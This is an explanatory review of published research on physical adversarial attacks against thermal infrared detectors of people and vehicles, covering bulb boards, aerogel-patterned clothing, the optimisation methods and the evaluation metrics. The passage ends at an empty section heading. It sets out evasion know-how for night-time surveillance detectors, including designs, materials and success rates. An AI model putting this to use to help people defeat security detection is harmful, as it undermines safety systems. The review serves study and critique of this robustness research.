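# Adversarial attacks on infrared and thermal target detection in Chinese research

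## How thermal detectors see people and vehicles, and how attacks on them are scored

A thermal camera forms images from the heat that objects radiate, so it works in the dark. Police forces, border guards, armies and some carmakers use such cameras at night, and increasingly a detector processes the images before a person sees them. A detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Since 2021, researchers at Chinese universities and military institutes have reported that detectors miss people and vehicles carrying a pattern of warmer and cooler areas optimised by computer to evade detection. The first of these studies came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, tested a hand-held board fitted with bulbs.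 At the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, report success rates of up to 91.55 per cent in outdoor trials with a panel that can switch its pattern. These results matter most at night, when a colour camera beside the thermal one records almost nothing and cannot compensate for a missed detection.

### What a thermal camera records

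Every object above absolute zero radiates, and a hotter object radiates more. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the total power:

$$j = \varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^{4}$$

Here $j$ is the power that leaves each square metre of surface, $T$ is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and $\sigma$ is a constant of about $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, $\varepsilon$, measures how strongly a surface radiates compared with an ideal radiator at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cloth, skin and most paints lie near 0.95, while polished metal can lie below 0.1. If a coat with a surface temperature of 30 °C is in front of a wall at 10 °C, and both have emissivity 0.95, the coat radiates about 454 watts per square metre and the wall about 345, so the coat stands out as the lighter shape.

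Typical thermal cameras detect only radiation between 8 and 14 micrometres, the band in which objects at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, therefore multiplies emissivity by the radiance of an ideal radiator at each wavelength. It then assumes that the camera's processing roughly preserves order, so that more radiance gives a lighter pixel. Much stronger assumptions would be unsafe, because many cameras rescale their grey levels to suit the scene.

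The law also leaves out reflection. An opaque surface reflects a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the radiation that reaches it from its surroundings, so a poor emitter is a good reflector. Suppose one part of the coat had an emissivity of 0.3. At 30 °C it would emit about 143 watts per square metre and reflect about 255 from surroundings at 10 °C. An ordinary surface at about 17 °C would send the camera the same total, so this part of the coat looks cooler than the rest although it is just as warm. *MEC-Patch* (2026), which simulates materials by their emissivity, argues that emission outweighs reflection in typical driving conditions. Reflection is larger in this example, but the paper's working assumption that lower emissivity makes a patch darker still holds as long as the target is warmer than its surroundings. When the two are at the same temperature, there is no contrast at any emissivity.

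A thermal image has a single grey channel, while a colour photograph has three and records lettering, cloth patterns and paint. Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that thermal images hold far less texture, and that an attacker cannot simply print a pattern, as in most attacks on ordinary cameras. Ink changes the visible light that a surface reflects but barely affects its temperature or its emissivity at long wavelengths, so indoors or at night a shirt with a bold print looks like a plain one in a thermal image. Heat also spreads sideways through materials and blurs fine detail, so *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) builds its attack from smooth, coarse shapes instead of the fine textures that work in visible light.

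Sunlight makes an exception. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, filmed printed boards with a colour camera and a thermal camera together and found that the colours warmed differently, black more than white and green more than red. In their model a surface in the sun warms until the heat it radiates, less the heat it takes in from surroundings at air temperature, equals the sunlight it absorbs:

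$$\varepsilon\sigma\,(T_{s}^{4} - T_{a}^{4}) = \alpha G$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, $G$ is the strength of the sunlight, $T_{s}$ is the temperature of the surface and $T_{a}$ that of the air. The formula ignores cooling by the air and so overstates the warming. It also shows when the effect ends: after dark $G$ is zero, every colour settles at the same temperature, and the print vanishes from the thermal image.

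### Heat, insulation, emissivity

An attacker can change two quantities in the radiation law, temperature and emissivity. The most direct method is to add or remove heat, as with bulbs or the hot and cold blocks stuck to pedestrians' clothes in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023). Chen and colleagues point out that heat diffuses, moving air carries it away and batteries run down, so the pattern's edges blur and its grey levels drift.

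Insulation slows the passage of body heat to the outer surface. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), from Beihang University in Beijing, reports that the covered region shows almost the same grey all over. This simplifies the simulation a good deal, since the computer can fix one grey value and search only for the best shape and position. However, the method depends on cool air. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), a later Tsinghua study by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, reports that insulating patches come close to body temperature in weather above about 30 °C, and the pattern fades.

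Changing the emissivity requires no temperature difference between neighbouring parts of the pattern, so the edges stay sharp. But passive materials come in only two or three usable grey levels, while the optimisation works most easily with a continuous range, so some of the result is lost when the researcher rounds it to the levels available. In practice the methods overlap. The aerogel in the Beihang experiments, for example, both insulates and has a low emissivity.

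### What the detector puts out and what the attack minimises

For each candidate object, a YOLO-type detector ("You Only Look Once", a widely used family that processes the image in one pass) predicts a box, given by its centre, width and height. It also predicts an objectness score between 0 and 1, which measures how likely the box is to contain any object, and a probability for each class, such as person or car. Some newer designs combine objectness and class probability into one score. The system reports a box only if its score exceeds a threshold the operator sets.

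To decide whether a predicted box matches a given person, researchers use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box shares with the hand-drawn box divided by the total area the two cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A prediction usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Most attacks go for the objectness score, because a box whose score falls below the threshold disappears together with its position and class. The 2021 paper by Zhu and colleagues states the aim in a form that most later studies share:

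$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\in \mathcal{T}}\ f_{\text{obj}}^{(i)}(\tilde{x}_{t},\theta)$$

The attacker changes only the pattern $\delta$. $N$ is the number of people in the training images, indexed by $i$. $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of random transformations (rotation, scale, noise, brightness, contrast), $t$ is one draw from the set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. $\tilde{x}_{t}$ is the image with the transformed pattern pasted in. The detector's weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and $f_{\text{obj}}^{(i)}$ is the objectness score the detector gives to person $i$.

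The computer pastes the pattern into an image, applies a random transformation and runs the detector. It then works backwards through the network to find a small change to the pattern that would lower the detector's score, makes that change and repeats the process. Averaging over people gives one pattern that should work on anybody. The computer also averages over transformations, which is meant to keep the pattern effective when a real camera sees it tilted, distant or noisy. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

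However, a pattern that fails completely from one side may still reach a low average, and a guard may be standing on that side. *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Beihang survey of 114 papers, describes a variant that averages only over the most damaging transformations.

Many studies add a penalty to the basic formula for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which no real material could reproduce. In the 2026 Tsinghua study, Zhu and colleagues count only boxes that overlap the intended person, because other pedestrians in the background street scenes would otherwise interfere with the search. Chen and colleagues attack the network's intermediate results instead of the final score, pushing the target's features towards those of the background.

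### Average precision and attack success rate

Average precision (AP) is one of the two main measures in the results. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of the people present that it finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, and its best possible value is 1. Studies report how far an attack lowers AP.

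A fall in AP can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting value, so a drop from 0.85 to 0.40 is a loss of either 45 points or 53 per cent. In their digital test of 2021, Zhu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by treating the detector's output on the untouched images as ground truth, so that AP started at 100 per cent. As a result, people the detector missed in the untouched images do not affect the score.

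Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets that the detector misses at a fixed threshold. It is easier to picture than AP but also easier to inflate, and its definition varies between papers. Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the number of undetected people by the number of annotated people. Peng and colleagues define ASR as the relative loss of recall, $1 - R_{\text{adv}}/R$, where $R$ is the recall on clean images and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the recall under attack. Long and colleagues likewise compare the number of detections with and without the patch. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 people when they wear ordinary clothes and 30 when they carry the pattern. The first definition gives an ASR of 70 per cent, and the other two give 67 per cent.

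The IoU rule also inflates the count of misses. A box around only a person's legs covers less than half of the box around the full figure, so its IoU is below 0.5 and it counts as a miss, even though a guard at a screen would still see an alarm in the right place.

### One film, two thresholds

The threshold affects the result more than the definition does. In this invented example, a camera films one person for 100 frames in each of three outfits. The table sorts the frames by the highest score the detector gives to a box on that person.

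| Outfit | Score below 0.5 | Score 0.5 to 0.7 | Score above 0.7 | ASR at threshold 0.5 | ASR at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 40 frames | 35 frames | 25 frames | 40% | 75% |
| Random pattern, same material | 10 frames | 25 frames | 65 frames | 10% | 35% |
| Ordinary clothing | 2 frames | 6 frames | 92 frames | 2% | 8% |

The same 100 frames of the optimised pattern can give an attack success rate (ASR) of 40 or 75 per cent, depending on the detector's confidence threshold. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the second would make the attack look almost twice as effective. In their 2026 Tsinghua study, Zhu and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on real data and confirmed that ASR rises with the threshold. They chose 0.7, which they defend as close to common practice, because lower thresholds produce more false detections and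 very high ones miss ordinary pedestrians. Long and colleagues use 0.5, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable. An operator more worried about missing an intruder than about false alarms would set the threshold lower than either paper does, and the attack would succeed less often.

The lower rows of the table are the controls. At threshold 0.7 the detector would have missed 8 of the 75 frames without the attack. Another 27 percentage points come from wearing the material in any arrangement, which breaks up the familiar shape of a warm body. The last 40 points come from the optimisation. Real results divide in a similar way. In the digital test of the 2026 study, the optimised pattern reached an ASR of 86.38 per cent, a random arrangement 38.19 per cent and ordinary clothing 4.65 per cent. In the 2021 digital test, the optimised patch lowered AP by 64.12 per cent, a blank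 patch by 29.69 per cent and random noise by 25.05 per cent. A study that compares its pattern only with ordinary clothing therefore attributes to the algorithm an effect that plain insulation might have partly produced.

ASR is also measured per frame, but a guard cares whether a person is detected at any point during an encounter. If a detector misses a person in 80 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 11 per cent. Successive frames resemble each other, so the true chance is higher, but it can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone.

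### White-box, black-box and transfer

The formula above needs the detector's weights, because the computer has to trace the score back through the network. A white-box attack has access to the weights, and a black-box attack does not. Some black-box attacks query the detector, look only at its outputs and keep whatever variation lowers the score. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* does this with the position, angle, length and shade of its blocks. In others, the attacker optimises a pattern on their own network and hopes that it will also work on the target network. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Transfer matters most for real use, since the owner of a surveillance system does not publish its weights.

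Attacks often transfer poorly between detectors. The patch that Zhu and colleagues optimised against YOLOv3 in 2021 lowered the AP of Cascade R-CNN by only 11.60 per cent and that of RetinaNet by 25.86 per cent in the digital test. An ensemble attack, which minimises the sum of several detectors' scores, transferred better. Optimised against YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN together, it lowered AP by 35.28 per cent for Cascade R-CNN and 46.95 per cent for RetinaNet. However, Cascade R-CNN extends the design of Faster R-CNN, so it was similar to one of the detectors in the ensemble. The paper also gives no blank-patch figure for Cascade R-CNN or RetinaNet, although a blank patch alone lowered YOLOv3's AP by nearly 30 per cent.

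Changing only the network is a less demanding test of an attack than changing the network, the camera and the training images together. *Thermal Topology Collapse* partly covers the harder test by using nine detectors and five datasets.

### From Californian roads to filmed volunteers

According to Peng and colleagues, researchers usually model the pattern on a computer, optimise it, then make the object and test it in front of a camera. For thermal images, the first two steps need annotated images, which the Tsinghua studies took from FLIR ADAS, a public dataset from the American camera maker FLIR. Version 1.3 contains 10,228 thermal images of streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California, recorded between November and May with a thermal camera designed for cars. Annotators marked people, dogs, cars and bicycles by hand.

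The researchers take a detector already trained on ordinary colour photographs and continue training it on the thermal images, which is called fine-tuning. In the 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues used 7,160 images for training and 3,068 for testing, and their YOLOv9 detector reached an AP of 0.95 for people on the test images. The 2021 study kept only images with people more than 120 pixels tall, which left 1,011. Its YOLOv3 detector scored 0.99 on the training images but 0.85 on the test images, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training images.

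The camera's vertical field of view of 37 degrees is spread over 512 pixels, so a person 1.75 metres tall fills 120 pixels at a distance of about 11 metres. The paper does not point this out, but its height limit meant that the first detector in this literature learned only from people at close range. The training images were also all taken from road level on the Californian coast in the cooler half of the year. A camera on a mast watching a fence at 200 metres produces very different images. Research on vehicles often uses aerial collections instead, such as DroneVehicle, which Long and colleagues combined with their own drone footage.

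The digital test comes next. A computer pastes the finished pattern into stored test images and counts how many targets the detector misses. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times under identical conditions, but it leaves out much of what happens between a real surface and a camera lens, which the physical trial includes. Volunteers wear or carry the object while a thermal camera films them, and careful teams have the same people repeat the same movements with the control item and in ordinary clothes. Vehicle trials do the same with a car. Attacks usually score lower in physical trials than in digital tests. In the 2021 study, the loss of AP was 64.12 per cent in the digital test and 34.48 per cent in the physical trial, which used a different camera from the one used to record the dataset.

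The number of frames in such a trial is a poor measure of its effective sample size. The 2026 Tsinghua study scored 6,000 images, but they came from 100 videos of eight volunteers, and a fixed camera filming a person who turns slowly records many nearly identical frames. The images therefore capture differences in build, clothing and body heat among only eight people.

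## Tsinghua's bulb board and aerogel clothing, 2021 to 2022

Most later papers on physical attacks against thermal detectors build on or argue against two designs from Tsinghua University. Zhu and colleagues presented a hand-held bulb board at the AI conference AAAI in 2021. Zhu, Hu and colleagues presented clothing with an insulating pattern in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) at the computer vision conference CVPR. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, calls the board the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. The field was still tiny at the end of 2022, when the literature review in *HOTCOLD Block* (2022), which presents another wearable attack, counted only these two publications on the security of thermal imaging. It missed at least one other, a board that a team led by Kim made that year from materials with different emissivities, according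 to the literature review in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 paper.

Both designs attacked YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. This was a sensible choice in 2021, because an earlier comparison on thermal video had found YOLOv3 much faster than its rivals and about as accurate as the best of them. It is now old, and the Tsinghua group had moved to YOLOv9 by 2026. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Xi'an Jiaotong University, still uses YOLOv3 to compare attacks but adds the newer YOLOv8 as a check. The results from 2021 and 2022 are therefore more useful for comparing a pattern with its controls than for predicting what a detector installed today would miss.

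### From a noisy patch to glowing spots

In 2021 Zhu and colleagues began with a method that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé had used successfully on ordinary cameras in 2019. The earlier team had used a computer to choose the colour of every pixel in a printed patch, which hid the person holding it from a detector. The Tsinghua team did the same in shades of grey, and in simulation their patch lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) by 74.57 per cent.

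The researchers still abandoned the patch because it was full of grey noise that changed abruptly from one pixel to the next, and they saw no way to produce such a pattern in heat.

So the team reversed the order of work. They chose a heat source first, measured what it looked like to a thermal camera, and allowed the computer to use only that shape. Small bulbs suited them because a bulb's visible brightness is a good guide to its temperature. In a thermal image, a single bulb appeared as a round spot, hottest in the middle and fading smoothly outwards. Zhu and colleagues read off the temperatures along several lines through the centre and found that a Gaussian curve, the familiar bell shape, fitted them closely. They could then describe bulb number $i$ by a two-dimensional Gaussian:

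$$g^{(i)}(x,y) = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-p_x^{(i)})^2 + (y-p_y^{(i)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates of a pixel, $p_x^{(i)}$ and $p_y^{(i)}$ are the coordinates of the bulb's centre, $s$ is the height of the peak and $\sigma$ sets how far the warmth spreads. The simulated patch is a uniform background $\mu$ plus the sum of all the spots:

$$P(x,y) = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{M} g^{(i)}(x,y)$$

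The measurements fix $s$ and $\sigma$, so the computer can change only the positions of the $M$ spots. Bulbs can therefore form any pattern it finds, to within the accuracy of the fit.

The formula also suits the optimisation method, which needs to know how the detector's score would respond to a small change in the pattern. A Gaussian is smooth, so moving its centre slightly changes the surrounding pixels slightly and in a predictable way:

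$$\frac{\partial g^{(i)}}{\partial p_x^{(i)}} = g^{(i)}(x,y)\,\frac{x-p_x^{(i)}}{\sigma^2}$$

If lightening the pixels to the right of a spot would lower the score, the computer moves the spot to the right. If it could change each pixel independently, it would lighten those pixels one by one.

According to the paper, this design has about a thousand times fewer adjustable values than the pixel patch. It was also less effective, with an AP loss in simulation of 64.12 per cent, compared with 74.57 per cent for the pixel patch. Adding more spots recovered little of that difference. The loss rose from 46.02 per cent with the fewest spots tested to 66.88 per cent with the most, but nearly all of the gain came before the number the team chose.

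The simulation pasted the patch onto each person's upper body and randomly varied its angle, position, brightness, contrast and noise. The team found that the camera corrected its temperature readings for distance, so the same grey values worked for people near and far.

The blank patch and the random-noise patch each had less than half the effect of the optimised patch, so the optimised patch did more than cover part of the body. However, neither control contains warm spots, so they don't isolate what the optimisation contributed. A fairer comparison would have placed the same number of Gaussian spots at random, but the paper doesn't report one.

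When Zhu and colleagues doubled each side of the patch, YOLOv3's AP fell by 95.42 per cent, and when they halved each side, most of the effect disappeared. They regard the smaller size as the limit of the method. The 95.42 per cent figure needs some caution because a patch with doubled sides covers four times the area, so even a blank one would hide far more of the person. The paper gives no blank-patch result at that size.

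### The board in front of a real camera

For the physical trial, the team set the bulbs on a cardboard panel in the positions the computer had found. The board cost less than five US dollars. Several people walked the same path three times in front of a thermal camera, once with the optimised board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with empty hands. The team recorded 20 videos of 5 to 10 seconds each, half indoors and half outdoors. The walkers were 3 to 15 metres from the camera and up to 45 degrees to either side of it.

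Each condition supplied 1,853 frames, about a minute of film at 30 frames a second. The optimised board lowered YOLOv3's AP by 34.48 per cent and the blank board by 14.91 per cent. Both losses are roughly half of those in simulation, so the pattern and the plain obstruction weakened to a similar degree in the real world. The gap of nearly 20 points between the two boards is the evidence for the attack. As in the simulation, though, the team did not test a board with bulbs in random positions, so some of the gap may come from warm spots in any arrangement.

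The paper's example pictures make the attack look more effective than these figures do. In them, YOLOv3 finds everyone who holds a blank board or nothing and misses everyone who holds the bulbs. Precision is never above 1, so AP can't be greater than the highest recall the detector reaches, which limits how typical these misses can be. If AP was close to 100 per cent for people with empty hands, the 34.48 per cent loss left it at about 65 per cent, and at its lowest threshold the detector must still have found at least about two thirds of the people carrying the board.

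The trial also tested the board only where it was likely to work. When someone holds the panel in front of their chest, a camera ahead sees it, but a camera behind sees an ordinary warm back. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, the Beihang study that used insulating material, says the bulbs are conspicuous and awkward to use, and that they add heat sources when a person trying to hide needs to cover them. This objection is fair wherever a human also watches the screen, because a cluster of hot spots would attract attention even when the detector missed the person.

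### Transfer to two other detectors

The pattern optimised against YOLOv3 alone lowered the AP of other detectors much less than that of YOLOv3. In simulation, optimising against the ensemble of three detectors instead roughly tripled the AP drop for Cascade R-CNN and nearly doubled it for RetinaNet.

Zhu and colleagues then made a second board from the ensemble pattern and repeated the physical trial. The AP of Cascade R-CNN fell by 21.67 per cent and that of RetinaNet by 25.17 per cent. The attack thus transferred from a simulation on some networks to a physical object in front of others, but it is unclear how much of the drop the ensemble caused, because the paper gives no physical results on these two detectors for the board that targeted YOLOv3 alone or for a blank board. A blank board had already lowered YOLOv3's AP by 14.91 per cent, so the pattern may have added only a few points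 against Cascade R-CNN.

### A pattern in two shades

Unlike the board, clothing leaves the wearer's hands free and can carry the pattern all the way around the body. The 2022 team, which had the same first author and the same senior researcher, Xiaolin Hu, as the bulb study, replaced the heat sources with aerogel, an extremely porous solid that conducts heat very poorly. Of the five materials the team compared, aerogel insulated best, and it stayed stable over time.

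Where aerogel covers the clothing, the surface stays cool and looks dark to the camera. Elsewhere, body heat comes through and the surface looks light. Because only these two shades were available, the team used a grid of dark and light cells. They called it a "QR code" pattern, and it resembles one, but it encodes nothing.

The usual optimisation method is hard to apply when each cell must be either dark or light. With grey pixels, the computer can make a cell one per cent darker and check whether the detector's score falls. A two-shade cell can't change by such a small amount, so there is no slope to follow. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, since a grid of only 100 cells has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

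*Infrared Invisible Clothing* uses a standard technique for this problem, the Gumbel-softmax. For each cell, the computer stores a probability $p_1$ that the cell is dark and a probability $p_0 = 1 - p_1$ that it is light. To produce a trial pattern, it draws two random numbers, $g_1$ and $g_0$, from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and calculates

$$y_1 = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_1 + g_1)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((\log p_1 + g_1)/\tau\big) + \exp\big((\log p_0 + g_0)/\tau\big)}$$

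The result $y_1$ lies between 0 (light) and 1 (dark). The setting $\tau$ is called the temperature, although it has nothing to do with heat. Lowering it pushes $y_1$ closer to 0 or 1. Suppose a cell has $p_1 = 0.6$ and the random draws are $g_1 = 0.2$ and $g_0 = 0.5$. The sums are then $-0.31$ for dark and $-0.42$ for light, so the sum for dark is slightly larger. At $\tau = 1$, $y_1$ is 0.53, a mid-grey. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.74, and at $\tau = 0.02$ it is 0.995, which is almost completely dark.

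The randomness comes only from $g_1$ and $g_0$, which don't depend on $p_1$. The computer can therefore calculate how a small change in $p_1$ would alter the cell, the image and finally the detector's score, and use this to adjust $p_1$. Over many rounds, the probabilities move towards 0 or 1, and the finished design takes the more likely shade for each cell. Because the search already works with nearly two-shade patterns, this final step changes little, which is an advantage over optimising in smooth greys and rounding at the end.

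### Why the pattern repeats

Unlike a flat board, clothing never shows the camera its whole pattern, because the tailor cuts the cloth into panels, the fabric folds, and the wearer turns or moves an arm across the chest. Any of these would spoil an effect that depended on one complete picture in the middle of the chest.

The answer in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* was to optimise a small tile and repeat it across the cloth in both directions. If the tile has side $L$, the pattern satisfies

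$$P(x+L,\,y) = P(x,\,y+L) = P(x,\,y)$$

This helps because it limits the number of different views. If a tile of four cells, A, B, C and D, repeats along a row (ABCDABCDABCD), a window four cells wide can show only ABCD, BCDA, CDAB or DABC, however long the row is. Each view contains every cell of the tile. A row of 100 cells that never repeated would have 97 different views, and the computer would have to make each of them work.

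During the optimisation, the computer crops the repeated pattern at random places, deforms it at random to imitate folds, and pastes it onto people in the training images. It keeps changes that lower the detector's average score across these versions. This technique, expectation over transformation, here accounts for variation in tailoring as well as in angle and noise. The cloth can be made into a garment of any cut because the pattern is not optimised for a particular one.

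Because the pattern repeats, the computer has far fewer cells to choose than it would with a whole shirt and can't put one design on the chest and another on the sleeve. A view also contains the complete pattern only if it is at least as wide as a tile, and a sleeve or a narrow strip along the side of the body may not be.

### The clothing and its controls

In simulation, the optimised pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP by 87.7 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for a random pattern of the same kind and 30.1 per cent for a blank pattern. The physical trial described in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* had better controls than the bulb study, because the team compared clothing with the optimised pattern, clothing with a random pattern and fully insulated clothing.

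| Item | AP loss, simulation | AP loss, physical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, optimised (2021) | 64.12% | 34.48% |
| Blank board (2021) | 29.69% | 14.91% |
| Clothing, optimised pattern (2022) | 87.7% | 64.6% |
| Clothing, random pattern (2022) | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| Clothing, blank or fully insulated (2022) | 30.1% | 22.8% |

In the physical trial, breaking up the insulation at random caused a loss only 5.5 points greater than full insulation did, while the optimised arrangement caused a loss 36 points greater than the random one. The 36-point gap is the strongest evidence in either study that the computer's search matters in front of a real camera, because the random and optimised garments differed only in layout.

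Surprisingly, the gap between the optimised and random patterns was wider in the physical trial than in simulation, where it was about 30 points. The random pattern lost half its effect in the physical trial, while the optimised one lost only about a quarter. One possible reason is that the optimised pattern had been designed to work despite folds and odd angles.

The clothing's 64.6 per cent and the board's 34.48 per cent are not a fair comparison of insulation and bulbs, because the clothing covered far more of the body than a hand-held board does. Within the clothing trial, a difference of 36 points is unlikely to disappear with other wearers, but the 5.5-point difference between a random pattern and full insulation easily could.

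Yong and colleagues have since objected that some infrared attacks succeed more than 90 per cent of the time at a confidence threshold of 0.7 but less than 20 per cent of the time at 0.4, because they lower the detector's score only slightly. This objection applies less to the Tsinghua results from 2021 and 2022, because average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. However, AP does not show how many people an alarm system would miss at a particular setting. If AP started close to 100 per cent, the remaining 35 per cent or so means that the detector still found at least a third of the wearers at its lowest threshold.

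### Why full insulation hides a person less well

In the trial, clothing that insulated only in selected cells lowered AP by 64.6 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for clothing that insulated everywhere.

Insulation makes a surface cooler, but it hides a person only if that surface matches the background. An insulated jacket with an outer surface at 14 °C and an emissivity of 0.95 would radiate about 365 watts per square metre. It would look slightly lighter than a wall at 10 °C, which radiates about 345, and darker than a wall at 20 °C, which radiates about 397. Only a background very close to 14 °C would conceal the jacket, and the wearer's face and hands would still be visible.

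A detector also doesn't need warmth to recognise a person. It learns what people look like from its training images, which here came from Californian streets between November and May, when many pedestrians wear coats. A figure with a warm head and an evenly dim body is probably common in them. The bulb study fits this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues changed the grey level of their blank patch, its effect stayed about the same, which suggests that the shade of an even surface matters much less than its evenness.

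A pattern of dark and light cells puts edges in the middle of the body, where the network has learned to associate people with a more even surface. The optimisation places the cells where they lower the detector's score most. The pattern doesn't have to match the background, so the wearer may be easy for a person to see while the detector draws no box.

When Zhu and colleagues added more insulating squares to the simulated clothing in the group's 2026 study, the attack success rate rose to 86.38 per cent, then fell to 83.73 per cent. They connect the decline with the weak result for full insulation in 2022. Larger squares also did worse beyond a certain size, at 78.12 per cent for the largest. Covering too much of the body makes the clothing more like a plain insulated suit.

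The 2022 trial made this comparison with a detector that looks for the shape of people. A simpler alarm that reacts to any hot area would probably give the opposite result, because full insulation removes more heat from the image than a pattern does.

### Side views, distance and a different kind of detector

Clothing of this kind works less well from the side than from the front or back, as Zhu and colleagues found with their 2026 design. A person is narrower from the side, so the camera sees fewer cells, and the arm hides some of those. The title of the 2022 paper describes hiding "at multiple angles", and the clothing does work from more angles than a hand-held board, but a guard post with two cameras at right angles would often have one that sees the wearer from the side.

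The success rate of the 2026 clothing also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, as it would for any pattern of dark and light cells. For a camera like the one that recorded the training images, a person 1.75 metres tall is about 170 pixels high at 8 metres and about 27 at 50 metres, so a detail one twentieth of the wearer's height shrinks from about eight pixels to little more than one. As the dark and light cells merge into an even grey, the pattern becomes ordinary partial insulation, which on its own hides a person poorly. Perimeter cameras usually watch people at much more than 8 metres, so for surveillance this limit matters more than the weaker side view, though it matters much less in a corridor or at a doorway.

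The third limit is how well the pattern transfers to detectors it wasn't optimised against. Like the bulb study, the clothing study used an ensemble of detectors to improve transfer, but how well this works depends partly on the type of network. YOLOv3 and the R-CNN detectors are convolutional networks, which analyse an object by combining small neighbouring patches of the image. DETR and its relatives add a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. In the group's 2026 simulations, a pattern optimised against YOLOv9 alone succeeded less often against these transformer-based detectors than against other YOLO and R-CNN models. A transformer may rely more on the positions of the head and legs and less on the texture of the torso, although success rates alone can't establish the cause. The Tsinghua group then included Deformable DETR in the ensemble for its 2026 clothing.

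### Heaters in clothing, and the verdict of later work

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023) briefly combined the group's two ideas in *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes*, putting flexible carbon fibre heaters into clothing and again attacking YOLOv3. Unlike the bulb study, this one included a control with the same heat sources in random positions. The optimised layout lowered AP by 66.33 per cent in simulation and 43.95 per cent in the physical trial, compared with 31.33 and 19.21 per cent for the random layout. Random heaters thus produced a little under half of the optimised layout's effect in both tests. If the same was true of bulbs, a large part of the board's lead over a blank panel came from having warm spots, wherever they were placed.

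Later researchers have not always described the two original designs accurately. *Thermal Topology Collapse*, the 2026 paper on smooth cold patches, correctly classes both as white-box attacks that a human observer would notice, but wrongly calls them "instance-specific", meaning that they compute a new pattern for each person or image. The 2021 objective averages the detector's score over all the people in the training set to find one pattern for everybody, and several people used the same board in the trial. Yong and colleagues place both designs among attacks that draw a shape on a fixed grid of pixels. This fits the clothing, but the bulbs could be placed anywhere on the board.

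In 2026 Zhu and colleagues described several weaknesses in their 2022 clothing. They had designed the pattern on flat images, without a three-dimensional model of the body or the garment, which they said left a wide gap between the simulation and the finished clothes. They had also fixed the insulation to the outside, where it looked strange to the naked eye. Making the clothes had taken seven people 15 days.

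## Tsinghua's clothing designed on a 3D thermal model, 2026

For their 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues switched from designing on flat images to designing on a three-dimensional computer model of a dressed person. They also put the aerogel inside the garment, so that the clothing looks like an ordinary coat to the naked eye. In their physical trial, YOLOv9 missed people wearing it in about four out of five images. Few teams in this field have reported a trial in as much detail. They call the study the first to investigate physical infrared attacks with 3D modelling, but this can be true at most for attacks on person detectors, because the same group had already used 3D modelling to design thermal stickers for cars in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024).

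### A coat covered in thermal photographs

The model consists of two meshes, surfaces built from thousands of small flat facets, one for the body and one for the coat. The team photographed real people and clothes with a thermal camera, because turning an existing colour model grey would not have reproduced a thermal image. They unfolded each mesh into a flat map and pasted the matching piece of photograph onto each part by hand. Where a photograph didn't fit, they stretched it, and where an arm had hidden part of the coat, they joined photographs from several angles. Software then wraps the map around the mesh and draws the figure from any direction.

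A coat looks different on a thermal camera in a heated room than on a cold street, so the team photographed the same clothes by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, and gave the model four surfaces to match these conditions. The computer switched between the surfaces at random while searching for a pattern.

The 3D model also removes the need for a repeating tile like the one on the 2022 clothing. The computer can calculate which part of the coat is visible from each direction, how the sides curve away and what the arms cover, so the back can have a different arrangement from the sides. But the pattern suits only one cut of garment, and the computer designed it on a single figure, 1.75 metres tall and standing with its arms down.

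It is hard to say how much the real photographs contribute, because Zhu and colleagues give no success rate for clothing designed on a model with plain grey surfaces. They print pictures of the two models side by side, and theirs has visibly more detail. Indirect evidence hints that the photographs help. Their clothing's attack success rate (ASR) fell by 6 to 10 points between simulation and physical trial, while the reduction in average precision (AP) reported in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* shrank by 23 points, though the two papers used different measures and detectors.

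### How the search works

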